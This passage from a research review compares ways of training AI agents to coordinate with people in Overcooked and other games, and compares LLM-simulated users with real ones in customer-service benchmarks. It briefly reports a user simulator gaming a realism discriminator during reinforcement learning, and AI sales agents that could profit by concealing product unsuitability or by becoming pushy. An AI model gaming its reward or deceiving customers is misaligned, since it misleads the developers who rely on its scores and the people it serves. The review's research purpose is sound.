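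Carroll and colleagues had also suggested an experiment that could test the idea more directly by training a single self-play agent on arbitrary kitchens, so that variety comes from the surroundings rather than the partner. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, in effect did this with a program that generates kitchens. They tested the agent with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens it had not trained in. People scored higher with it than with self-play or Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in those kitchens, but lower than with agents from another method, which makes a self-play partner act partly at random.

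This is strong evidence that self-play can produce a decent partner for people if the training is varied enough, although the generated kitchens reused the walls of the five originals. Varying the training partners as well appears to help. Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners, and 73 people scored higher with the resulting agent than with agents whose training had varied only the kitchens or only the partners.

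None of these experiments isolates the value of human habits in a training partner. To do that, researchers would need to train agents with two partners that are equally skilled and equally random, only one of which behaves like a person, and then test both agents with real players. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 study, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that an agent trained for general robustness never learns the particular quirks of human play, while one trained with a human model could, at least in theory, learn to exploit them and work more efficiently. Shah also suggested combining the two approaches by training an agent broadly first and then fine-tuning it on the task with people in mind.

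## Comparisons of human partners with simulated ones

An artificial partner can be useful for training an agent even if it is unlike a person, as Fictitious Co-Play showed. The differences matter more when researchers use artificial partners to predict how well an agent will do with people. Researchers can measure these differences by giving people and artificial partners the same task.

### Skill and pace

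Half-trained self-play agents, as noted earlier, are poor substitutes for human beginners. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, a study by Arizona State University researchers, compared the two in Overcooked and found that the agents also improved in a different pattern from people.

This is plausible. A network begins with random moves, so halfway through training it may do some steps perfectly and others almost at random. A first-time human player already understands that onions go in the pot, and is more likely to be slow or stand in the way.

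Language models tend to know more than the people they simulate. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer questions more accurately than people do, and that simulated pupils and web searchers show a "curse of knowledge".

Besides playing Overcooked more slowly, people explain what they want more gradually than simulated users do in conversation. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, split the requests in real chatbot conversations into parts and tracked when users mentioned each one. Real users covered 56% of the parts in their first message, while two language models prompted to act as users covered 70% to 77%. Real users also wrote about 34 words per part, compared with 77 to 190 for the six prompted models. An agent tested only with simulated users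 therefore gets little practice with partly explained requests.

### Variability and learning during play

People divide up work in more ways than their clones do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared games played by cloned players with the human games that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in three Overcooked kitchens. For each game, it measured one player's share of the deliveries and of the onions put in pots. The clones covered only part of the human range, so a method that does well with them may still fail with, for example, a person who leaves all the deliveries to their partner.

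*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared groups of people with groups of language models in a game called Group Binary Search. In each of up to 15 rounds, every player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The players cannot talk or see each other's numbers. After each round they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games they also learn by how much. The human results came from a 2011 experiment, and the models played with the same targets and group sizes, from 2 to 17 players.

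Suppose three players learn that their total is 30 too high. If each subtracts 30, the total falls by 90 and is 60 too low. They could each subtract 10, or one player could subtract 30 while the others change nothing, but they have no way to agree on who does what.

Maini and colleagues measured volatility as the slope of the change in a group's total against its error. A slope of −1 means the group corrects the error exactly. People averaged −0.77 and the models −1.39. If the total was 20 too high, people would typically lower it by about 15 and the models by about 28, so groups of models often overshot the target and swung back and forth around it.

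The models also changed their numbers in almost every round, which the researchers call an action bias. People changed theirs less and less as the group got close. Some people, but no models, kept one number for a whole game, which gives the other players fewer changes to respond to. The share of people who did this rose from 4% in groups of two or three to 19% in groups of ten or more.

People also learned from one game to the next, needing about 0.9 fewer rounds with each successive game when the feedback gave only the direction of the error, and about 0.6 fewer when it gave the size. The models' results mostly did not change across games.

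Yet the models did not always score worse than people. In small groups with directional feedback, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus needed 6.7 rounds on average, compared with 9.3 for people. A simulated partner can match or beat people's scores while behaving very differently from them. Training can also change the action bias. When Maini and colleagues rewarded a small model for keeping its number and giving a coherent reason, it went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it, and the versions in between tended to play best.

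The models in the main comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave more consistently. No group mixed people with models, so the study does not show how well people would cope with a partner that keeps changing its behavior.

### How τ-bench simulates a customer

Many tests of language-model agents require a user, and another language model usually plays that role. The best-known example is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024. It tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

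The agent has a written company policy and tools for looking up and changing database records. The user simulator has a brief that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, or only the thermostat if no suitable keyboard is available. The simulator writes the customer's messages one at a time. Chen (2026) explains in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the simulator is instructed to reveal information gradually, make nothing up, and end the conversation only when the goal in the brief has been met.

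An automatic check then compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The agent either passes or fails. Because the simulator is a separate component, researchers can replace it with a person without changing the agent, the brief or the check.

### Communication and tolerance of errors

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with people in all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The table shows how often certain features appeared in the customer's messages when GPT-4o was the simulator.

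| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person typed just those. GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the details in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking, and the person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add bags to the wrong one.

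Zhou and colleagues combined such differences into the User-Sim Index. For each feature of behaviour, they compared the simulator's average M with the human average H:

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

Identical averages score 100, and GPT-4o's politeness scores about 48. Averaging related features gives four scores: D1 for style, D2 for how the customer shares information, D3 for clarification and D4 for reactions to errors. The index adds two more parts:

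USI = [ D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval ] / 6

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, across levels of task difficulty, between the agent's success rates with simulators and with people. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

On the index, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more faithful. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 59.2, well below GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. One weakness of the index is that it finds most features by matching words, so D4 also counts complaints unrelated to any error by the agent. It also mostly compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if all its customers were much alike.

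The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers supply everything the agent needs and tolerate its mistakes.

The simulators' feedback was also too favorable. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the human participants and scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than they did on a three-step scale. It also gave higher scores for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower scores for task completion.

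The automatic check was not a good substitute for people's judgement either. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. A higher success rate on τ-bench may therefore make little difference to the customer.

### Easier tasks, or errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also put people in the customer's role, but concluded that simulators underestimate agents on the hardest tasks and overestimate them on moderately difficult ones. Their participants, from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, each did four of 18 retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o.

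The choice of simulator affected an agent's success rate in a first comparison that used no human data. Across all the retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of about nine points between two published agents could therefore come entirely from the simulators their developers used.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with people in the United States. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator.

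How the researchers chose the tasks explains much of this pattern. They ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks that had succeeded in none of the runs, three that had succeeded in one, and so on up to five. The success rate with people can't be lower than the simulator's if that is 0%, or higher if it is 100%. Chance strengthens the pattern, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "hardest" tasks were probably easier than their results suggested.

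This way of choosing tasks also fixes the simulator's average at 50%. The average for people in the United States was about five points lower, so even here the simulator made the tasks somewhat easier overall. The "easy mode" result comes from overall success rates, which do not depend on how the tasks were sorted. However, the agent did worse with all four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

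The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. Some participants misunderstood the brief or carried out only part of it. Real customers may explain themselves badly, but they can't misread a brief, because they already know what they want. Zhou and colleagues discarded conversations in which a language model judged that the person had played the role poorly, which probably raised the success rate with people and narrowed the gap.

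Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite. Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases in 39% of the simulator's messages and 20% of people's. They did not find that the simulator was much wordier, so the difference in wordiness may depend on the model or the task.

The simulator also matched some groups better than others. In the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4% of those by speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the calibration error was 13.0 points for SAE speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and AAVE speakers.

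Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But all the speakers of Standard American English in the sample were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so dialect might not be the only cause.

### Goals beyond the score

Participants in both τ-bench studies had assigned goals, so none could simply decide not to buy. Chen studied 2,790 conversations between a language-model sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator the customer's profile and the real conversation up to some point, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

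The simulated messages were on average 0.09 points too close to buying for customers who later paid, and 0.40 points too close for those who did not. Customers who did not pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. An agent trained with such simulated customers could easily learn to be pushy.

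Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly shrank, and Chen concludes that a better prompt does not solve the problem. That conclusion may be too pessimistic. A real customer's next message reflects private doubts that later lead the customer not to pay, and the simulator has no access to those doubts. Even a perfect simulator would therefore make eventual non-buyers look too keen and eventual buyers not keen enough. The average error is better evidence of a fault in the simulator, and the new instructions removed most of it.

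Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, studied cases where the person and the AI want partly different things. They compared 2,000 simulated conversations with conversations involving 290 people. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something. For example, an AI sales agent could sell more by not mentioning that a product was unsuitable.

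The researchers varied five traits of the AI, including its warmth and its transparency (showing the other party some of its reasoning). In the simulated negotiations, the candidate's personality had the largest effects. With real people, the AI's traits mattered more, especially transparency.

In the sales scenario, a language model that scored the transcripts rated the transparent agent as less truthful in the simulated conversations but more truthful in those with people. The people themselves felt that it was less truthful. They may have trusted it less because its reasoning revealed that it had goals of its own.

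The finding about personality is weaker. The simulated users were designed to be high or low in agreeableness, but only 25 of the 290 people were low in it, so the study had little chance of detecting its effect in people. The analysis also included no significance tests for individual effects. The reversal over transparency is harder to explain by the mix of personalities, and is a good reason to test such design choices with people.

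### Attempts to make simulators more faithful

The easiest remedy is a better prompt, but results have been mixed. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% in people, and the overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues gave their simulator names and home cities from particular countries. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

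Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, had more success by choosing prompts that fit a theory of behaviour and testing them on games that were not used to choose them. They started with a game in which each player requests 11 to 20 units of money and gets a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than the other player. Their prompts described people who think different numbers of steps ahead, in proportions that matched earlier human results.

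In the next test, 4,500 people played 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320 new ones. The prompted agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as the same model without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as a standard game-theoretic equilibrium. This is a strong result for predicting someone's first move, but the comparison did not cover how people adapt to a partner afterwards, which matters more in a long collaboration.

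Another approach is to train the simulator on real users' messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models trained this way behave more like people than prompted assistants do. But one of them, UserLM-8B, scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index. It sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

Gul and colleagues tried to build a simulated user that behaves naturally and follows its brief. They first trained a model on real users' messages, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for covering the whole request, ending the conversation at the right time and being classified as real by a second network trained to distinguish real users from simulated ones. When they kept the second network fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to pass as real by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so they retrained the second network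 every 25 steps.

The finished simulator, UserLM-2.0, produced conversations that were both natural and complete 46.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with prompting alone and 80.2% for real conversations. UserLM-2.0's rate fell to 12.6% for requests with seven parts. Gul and colleagues trained and tested it only on ordinary chat, in which users don't inspect files or check an agent's work.

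Sounding human is also a limited goal for a simulator. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) had 360 people judge which of two replies a real user had written. A simulator could pass that test with every reply and still act unlike a person, for example by never refusing a bad offer.

A more practical test is whether agents do better after training with the simulator. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator trained on human conversations and reports that agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when both were tested with nine unfamiliar user models. But all nine were simulators and may share faults that people don't have.

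Simulated users that are harder to work with are not necessarily more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that assistants perform worse with more realistic simulated users. However, an agent will also perform worse with a simulator that stops following its instructions, as the specially trained models in Zhou and colleagues' study did.

Some tasks may not need a simulated user that closely imitates a person. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested a robot-control agent that asks the user questions to identify the right object. On 50 tasks, it succeeded 29 times with a simulated user and 27 times with a person, although the simulated answers averaged 30.2 words and the person's averaged 4.3. The extra failures with the person came mainly when a short answer didn't distinguish the target from similar objects.

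### Missing evidence on experts

None of these studies compared experts with simulations of experts. Zhou and colleagues recruited from a general pool of online workers and warn that their results may not apply to coding or clinical work. Seshadri and colleagues selected people by country, age and dialect, and Cohen and colleagues selected them by language and experience with online tasks. The Hanabi proxies described earlier come closer, but they have not been tested live with the players they copy.

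Experts took part in *SimAI* (2026) as judges. Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile for a condition they knew how to treat, interviewed four simulated patients based on it for 15 minutes each, and rated how realistic the patients were. This is a sensible way to check a simulated patient, but it doesn't measure how a simulated therapist would differ from a real one when working with an AI agent.

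The results for ordinary users do not show which way the error would go for experts. An expert might make an agent's job easier by asking precisely for what they need and catching mistakes early, or harder by holding the agent to standards they never mention. A simulator has only its brief and the underlying model's general knowledge, so it would lack the unwritten background that experienced developers found hard to pass on to an AI.

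## Experiments on which training partners prepare an agent for people

Fictitious Co-Play varied the conventions and skill of its training partners. Later studies varied other traits, such as the partners' goals, the routes they avoid or how fast they react. Some trained the agent with a copy of itself and varied the Overcooked kitchen instead. Most tests with people also used Overcooked, so the methods are fairly easy to compare, although the studies seldom compared their agents against the same set of competing methods.

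### Partners with other goals

The partners in Fictitious Co-Play all learned to maximize the game's score. A person may want something else as well, such as to make tomato soup when onion soup would earn more. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* proposes Hidden-Utility Self-Play, which trains some partners on a reward of their own:

hidden reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

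Each f measures a feature of play, such as how many tomatoes the partner puts in pots, and the weight w sets how much the partner is rewarded or penalized for it. Different weights produce partners with different habits. The researchers removed near-duplicates and added partners from Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP), an earlier method that rewards a group of partners for spreading their choices over many actions. They then trained the final agent with the resulting pool.

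They tested it with 60 volunteers in five groups, each assigned one kitchen. They compared it with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and a method that rewards partners for playing out their games differently. Participants first played freely to explore how the agents behaved, then tried to score as highly as possible.

In the two simpler onion kitchens, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, all four agents scored about the same. Hidden-Utility Self-Play did significantly better in Counter Circuit, where it passed onions across the middle counter more often than the other agents. It also scored substantially higher in Many Orders, which has three pots, because it collected soup from the middle pot, which the others tended to ignore.

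The most revealing kitchen was Distant Tomato, where onion soup is the better choice because the tomatoes are far away, but some people made tomato soup anyway. The other agents often added onions to a pot that already held tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. The Hidden-Utility agent did this least often, and it was the only one that correctly added tomatoes to a pot a person had started filling with them. When people chose onions, it scored about as well as the others.

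The method's most striking result was in Distant Tomato, where it scored ten times higher than its rivals, but its partner there was a script that only put tomatoes in pots, and real people are more flexible than that. The tests with people averaged 12 participants per kitchen, so they are better evidence that the agent copes with unusual preferences than of how many points it gains by doing so.

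### Partners with random actions, blocked routes or generated styles

A simpler way to make a partner less predictable is to have it make mistakes. Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T), a method from 2023, pairs the agent with a copy of itself that acts at random part of the time:

partner's policy = (1 − ε) · agent's policy + ε · random policy

If ε is 0.3, about three in ten of the partner's actions are random. The agent also learns to predict the partner's next action. This method outscored Jha and colleagues' agent in their test with people.

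Random slips put the agent in unfamiliar situations, but the partner is still following the same plan. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, give the partner a reason to change its plan. During training, they pick a situation from earlier games and penalize the partner for getting close to it:

partner's reward = game reward − α / (distance from the blocked situation + a small constant)

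The weight α sets the size of the penalty. The kitchen itself stays the same, but a partner that loses points on one side of Coordination Ring, for example, has a reason to go round the other way. The final agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners. It is always trained on the normal game score and is not told which situation is penalized.

Blocking an essential situation produces a partner from which an agent learns little. A partner that avoids picking up plates, for example, can't deliver soup. Kang and colleagues therefore estimate how much blocking each situation lowers the expected score (ΔV) and choose which to block with probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so every situation is equally likely to be chosen at first. By the end, a situation that lowers the expected score by 3 when blocked is chosen about a seventh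 as often as one that lowers it by 1.

Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five original kitchens. The order was balanced, and nobody knew which agent they were playing with. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen (p < .001). The table gives the average number of deliveries per game for six of the methods and their average cross-play scores over the same kitchens.

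| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

State blocking came first both in cross-play and with people, but the order of the five older methods is almost reversed between the two, so cross-play would have been a poor basis for choosing among them. E3T and MEP had the lowest cross-play scores and were the next best with people. Fictitious Co-Play beat E3T in cross-play in all five kitchens, yet E3T made nearly twice as many deliveries with people. If Asymmetric Advantages is left out because its scores are far higher than those in the other kitchens, self-play falls to last in cross-play, but Fictitious Co-Play and GAMMA still rank above E3T and MEP.

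State blocking borrows E3T's random actions and its prediction of the partner, so the same comparison also gives a rough measure of what blocking itself adds. When Kang and colleagues removed the blocked partners, the average cross-play score dropped from 279 to 126, the same as E3T's. With people, the full method beat E3T by only 0.3 deliveries per game, or about 12%. Part of that lead may come from tuning, since the researchers adjusted the penalty separately for each kitchen.

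GAMMA, the fourth method in the table, comes from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, a 2024 paper by Yancheng Liang and colleagues. It replaces a fixed list of partners with a generative model. The model learns from recorded games to summarize a player's style as a short list of numbers and to turn such a list back into behaviour. Kang and colleagues used 16 numbers. Drawing new numbers produces new partners, including some whose styles fall between those in the recordings.

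The recordings can come from artificial players or from people. The 2024 paper reports that the method improved scores with real people using either source, and that a small amount of human data could steer the model towards generating more human-like partners. GAMMA's 1.4 deliveries in the later test are hard to reconcile with those improvements, but that version was another team's implementation, and generated partners can only be as varied as the games the model learned from.

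### Many kitchens in place of many partners

Jha and colleagues asked whether an agent needs varied partners. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, trains an agent only with a copy of itself. It maximizes the average of J(π, π; m) over many kitchens m, where J(π₁, π₂; m) is the average score of policies π₁ and π₂ in kitchen m. Fictitious Co-Play averages over partners instead.

Jha and colleagues use a small game to explain why training in new kitchens should prepare an agent for new partners. Two players start on opposite sides of a grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. An ordinary self-play agent can learn "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. Training with many partners can teach the agent to take whichever square the other player leaves free, but in their tests this stopped working when the squares moved.

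An agent that faces new positions in every game can't rely on a fixed rule like "go up" and has to consider where the squares and the other player are. The cross-environment agent earned 0.931 on a layout it had never seen, playing with separately trained partners, while perfect responses earn 0.955.

Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ Overcooked kitchens. It places the pots, ingredients and serving areas at random and makes sure that players can still complete a soup. Agents that had trained in a single kitchen, including E3T and Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored nothing in 100 new kitchens.

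In a test with 80 people, 40 per kitchen, the agent significantly outperformed Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001), but E3T, whose agents had trained in the test kitchens, outperformed both.

E3T's lead probably does not come only from familiarity with the kitchen. The researchers also tested a version of their agent that had an extra 100 million steps of self-play in the test kitchen, and it too fell short of E3T. They suggest that their agent scores lower because it is more accommodating. It collided with people less than any other agent and got out of their way, which lowers the score when the person's own plan is slow. An agent that pushes ahead may therefore score higher even if it is a worse partner.

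Agents trained by self-play in varied kitchens still form conventions. Zhang and colleagues trained several cross-environment agents separately and put them in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring with an onion. Some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

### Varying kitchens and partners together

The next step is to vary both partners and kitchens during training. Jha and colleagues tried this without much success, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that an ordinary network could not handle so much variation. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains six partners by self-play in generated kitchens and keeps an early, a middle and a late copy of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. It then trains a new agent with these copies in kitchens that keep changing.

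The new agent has a second job, which is to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Training maximizes

average score − λ · prediction error

where λ is the weight of the prediction task. The agent knows its own action, so most of what it has to work out is what its partner will do. To predict that an onion will land in the pot, it needs to expect the partner to put it there. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores in cross-play.

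In a simpler game, two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. With new goal positions and new partners, Cross-Environment Cooperation earned about half as much as the combined method, which adds varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary self-play failed whenever the goals moved.

The 73 people in the test each played one game of 200 timesteps with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined method significantly outperformed the other five: Cross-Environment Cooperation, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, a method that trains partners with deliberately different conventions (CoMeDi), and one that rewards the agent for identifying its partner (PACE). All of these methods except Cross-Environment Cooperation had trained in the test kitchens, which makes the result more impressive. But the test did not include E3T, which had beaten Cross-Environment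 Cooperation in the same two kitchens a year earlier.

### Partners with human limits

None of these methods uses what psychologists know about human reactions. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) train partners that have to play well despite slow reactions and imprecise perception.

Their game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which players bring a spacecraft down between two flags. One partner controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. Each simulated partner has three delays drawn from ranges based on research into human reaction times:

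- 80 to 110 milliseconds, on average, to take in what is happening
- 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key
- 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start another action

The partner also does not detect small changes in speed or tilt until they add up to a threshold, which varies from partner to partner. The researchers trained 45 such partners on the ordinary game reward, so their play differs because of their limits rather than because of goals a designer invented.

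To see whether the partners resemble people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people in or connected to their department play the game alone, and compared their play with that of 45 limited and 45 unlimited agents on 22 features. People held the main engine on for an average of 562 milliseconds at a time, the limited agents for 353 and the unlimited agents for 98. People pressed a side thruster 0.94 times per second, the limited agents 1.62 times and the unlimited agents 6.12 times. The limited agents were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features.

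However, the agents were busier than people and corrected a tilt in 131 milliseconds, compared with 286 for people. They also varied much less from one another than people did in how long they held the main engine on. Slow reactions reproduce some of the rhythm of human play, but not hesitation or personal style.

Researchers don't yet know whether this improves training. In cross-play, agents trained with the limited partners did about as well with unfamiliar kinds of partner as agents from Fictitious Co-Play or population-based training. None of these agents has played with people yet. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with four types of agent, and to test whether cross-play predicts how the agents rank with people. The results from Overcooked give good reason to doubt that it will.

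### Social norms at a road crossing

Another approach is to work out the principles behind successful human coordination and give them to the agent directly. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for a road-crossing game in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on paths that cross at a single point. Each can only speed up, slow down or keep the same speed, and a game lasts about six seconds.

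Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the player controlling the vehicle ends on −100 and the one controlling the pedestrian ends on −150. This is a mixed-motive game, unlike Overcooked, because each player wants to go first but both want to avoid a crash.

The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people and compared the good ones with the bad. Three things set them apart:

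- **Outcome predictability.** In good games it soon became clear who would go first. The researchers measured this by entropy, h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where the pᵢ are the estimated probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, that the vehicle does, or that they collide. If all three are equally likely, h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, it is 0.57.
- **Value alignment.** One player pressed on while the other gave way, instead of both racing or both holding back.
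- **Advantage awareness.** The player who started closer or faster usually went first. When neither had a head start, the vehicle went first more often, perhaps because its player had less to lose in a crash.

Yang and colleagues wrote these principles into a prompt for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model was too slow to play live, so they trained a small network to copy its decisions. They did the same with three other prompts. In one they only described the game, in another they told the model to infer the other player's intentions, and in the third they told it to put avoiding collisions first.

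Twenty-four new participants each played 72 games, 18 with each agent, and believed that some of their opponents were human. The two players' combined score was nearly four times as high with the norms prompt as with the basic description, though ratios between average scores mean little in this game because scores can fall below zero. The combined score with the norms prompt was 51% higher than with the prompt to infer intentions, but only 12% higher than with the prompt to avoid collisions. Most of the improvement over the basic description therefore came from caution, which requires only one sentence of instruction.

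The combined score in the norms agent's games was also 43% higher than in games between people, though a different group of participants played those. People themselves earned more with the norms agent, 68 points on average, than with any of the other three agents.

Advantage awareness works much like a convention. If two identical agents approach the crossing, a rule that favours whoever is ahead determines which should yield, whereas predictability and a willingness to give way do not. People already follow this rule, so the agent did not have to invent it. In simulated games between copies of the same agent, versions without advantage awareness scored consistently lower.

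### Agreement between the rankings

Four of the Overcooked studies used methods similar enough to compare. The table ranks each study's agents by their scores with human partners, as far as the results support a ranking.

| Study | People | Order of scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* | 60 | Hidden-Utility Self-Play first in the harder kitchens, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play and MEP |
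| Jha and colleagues | 80 | E3T, then Cross-Environment Cooperation, then Fictitious Co-Play and self-play |
| Kang and colleagues | 40 | State blocking, E3T, MEP, then Fictitious Co-Play level with GAMMA, then self-play |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Cross-Environment Co-Play, ahead of Cross-Environment Cooperation, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE |

The studies agree most clearly that E3T beats Fictitious Co-Play. It did so in both studies that tested the two methods with people, although Jha and colleagues trained every agent for 3 billion steps and Kang and colleagues trained these two for only 30 million. Jha and colleagues also had no reason to favor E3T, which beat their own method. In each of the other three studies, the paper's own method did best. That is common in machine learning, but researchers know their own method best and may tune it more carefully than the methods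 they compare it with.

Fictitious Co-Play, the best method in 2021, lost in all four. In Kang and colleagues' study, it did only slightly better than self-play. They built its population from only 10 self-play runs, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a poor result, since the original method did fairly well with a human proxy when it used four runs.

No test with people has compared the methods at the top of the ranking, which are state blocking, Cross-Environment Co-Play and Hidden-Utility Self-Play, with one another. They also cannot be ranked by how far they beat Fictitious Co-Play, because each team trained its own version of Fictitious Co-Play, and the kitchens and game lengths differed.

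### Coverage, resemblance and adaptation

These methods might work because training covers more of the situations that people create, because the training partners resemble people, or because the agent learns to adapt to its partner during play.

Wider coverage has the most support from tests with people. E3T and Cross-Environment Cooperation both did better with people than Fictitious Co-Play, even though E3T's random actions don't look particularly human and Cross-Environment Cooperation has no varied partners.

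However, the amount of variety among the training partners is a poor predictor of how well an agent will work with people. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each pool differed in what they would do in the same situation. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the average was 0.30 for their own pool, 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play's, 0.34 for MEP's and 0.43 for CoMeDi's. CoMeDi had the most varied pool but was one of the losing methods. The winning method also used varied kitchens, so this result doesn't count against coverage in general, but it suggests that researchers can't improve an agent just by making its partners more different from one another.

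The value of training partners that resemble people is harder to judge. The best evidence for it comes from Distant Tomato, where agents that had never trained with a partner that preferred tomatoes ruined people's soup. But Hidden-Utility Self-Play created its partners from invented rewards, without any human data, and they helped because some of the invented preferences were ones that people have. Coverage and resemblance therefore partly overlap, since extra variety is useful only if it includes something people do. The planned Lunar Lander study could separate their effects better, because it compares partners that have human limits with equally large pools of partners that don't.

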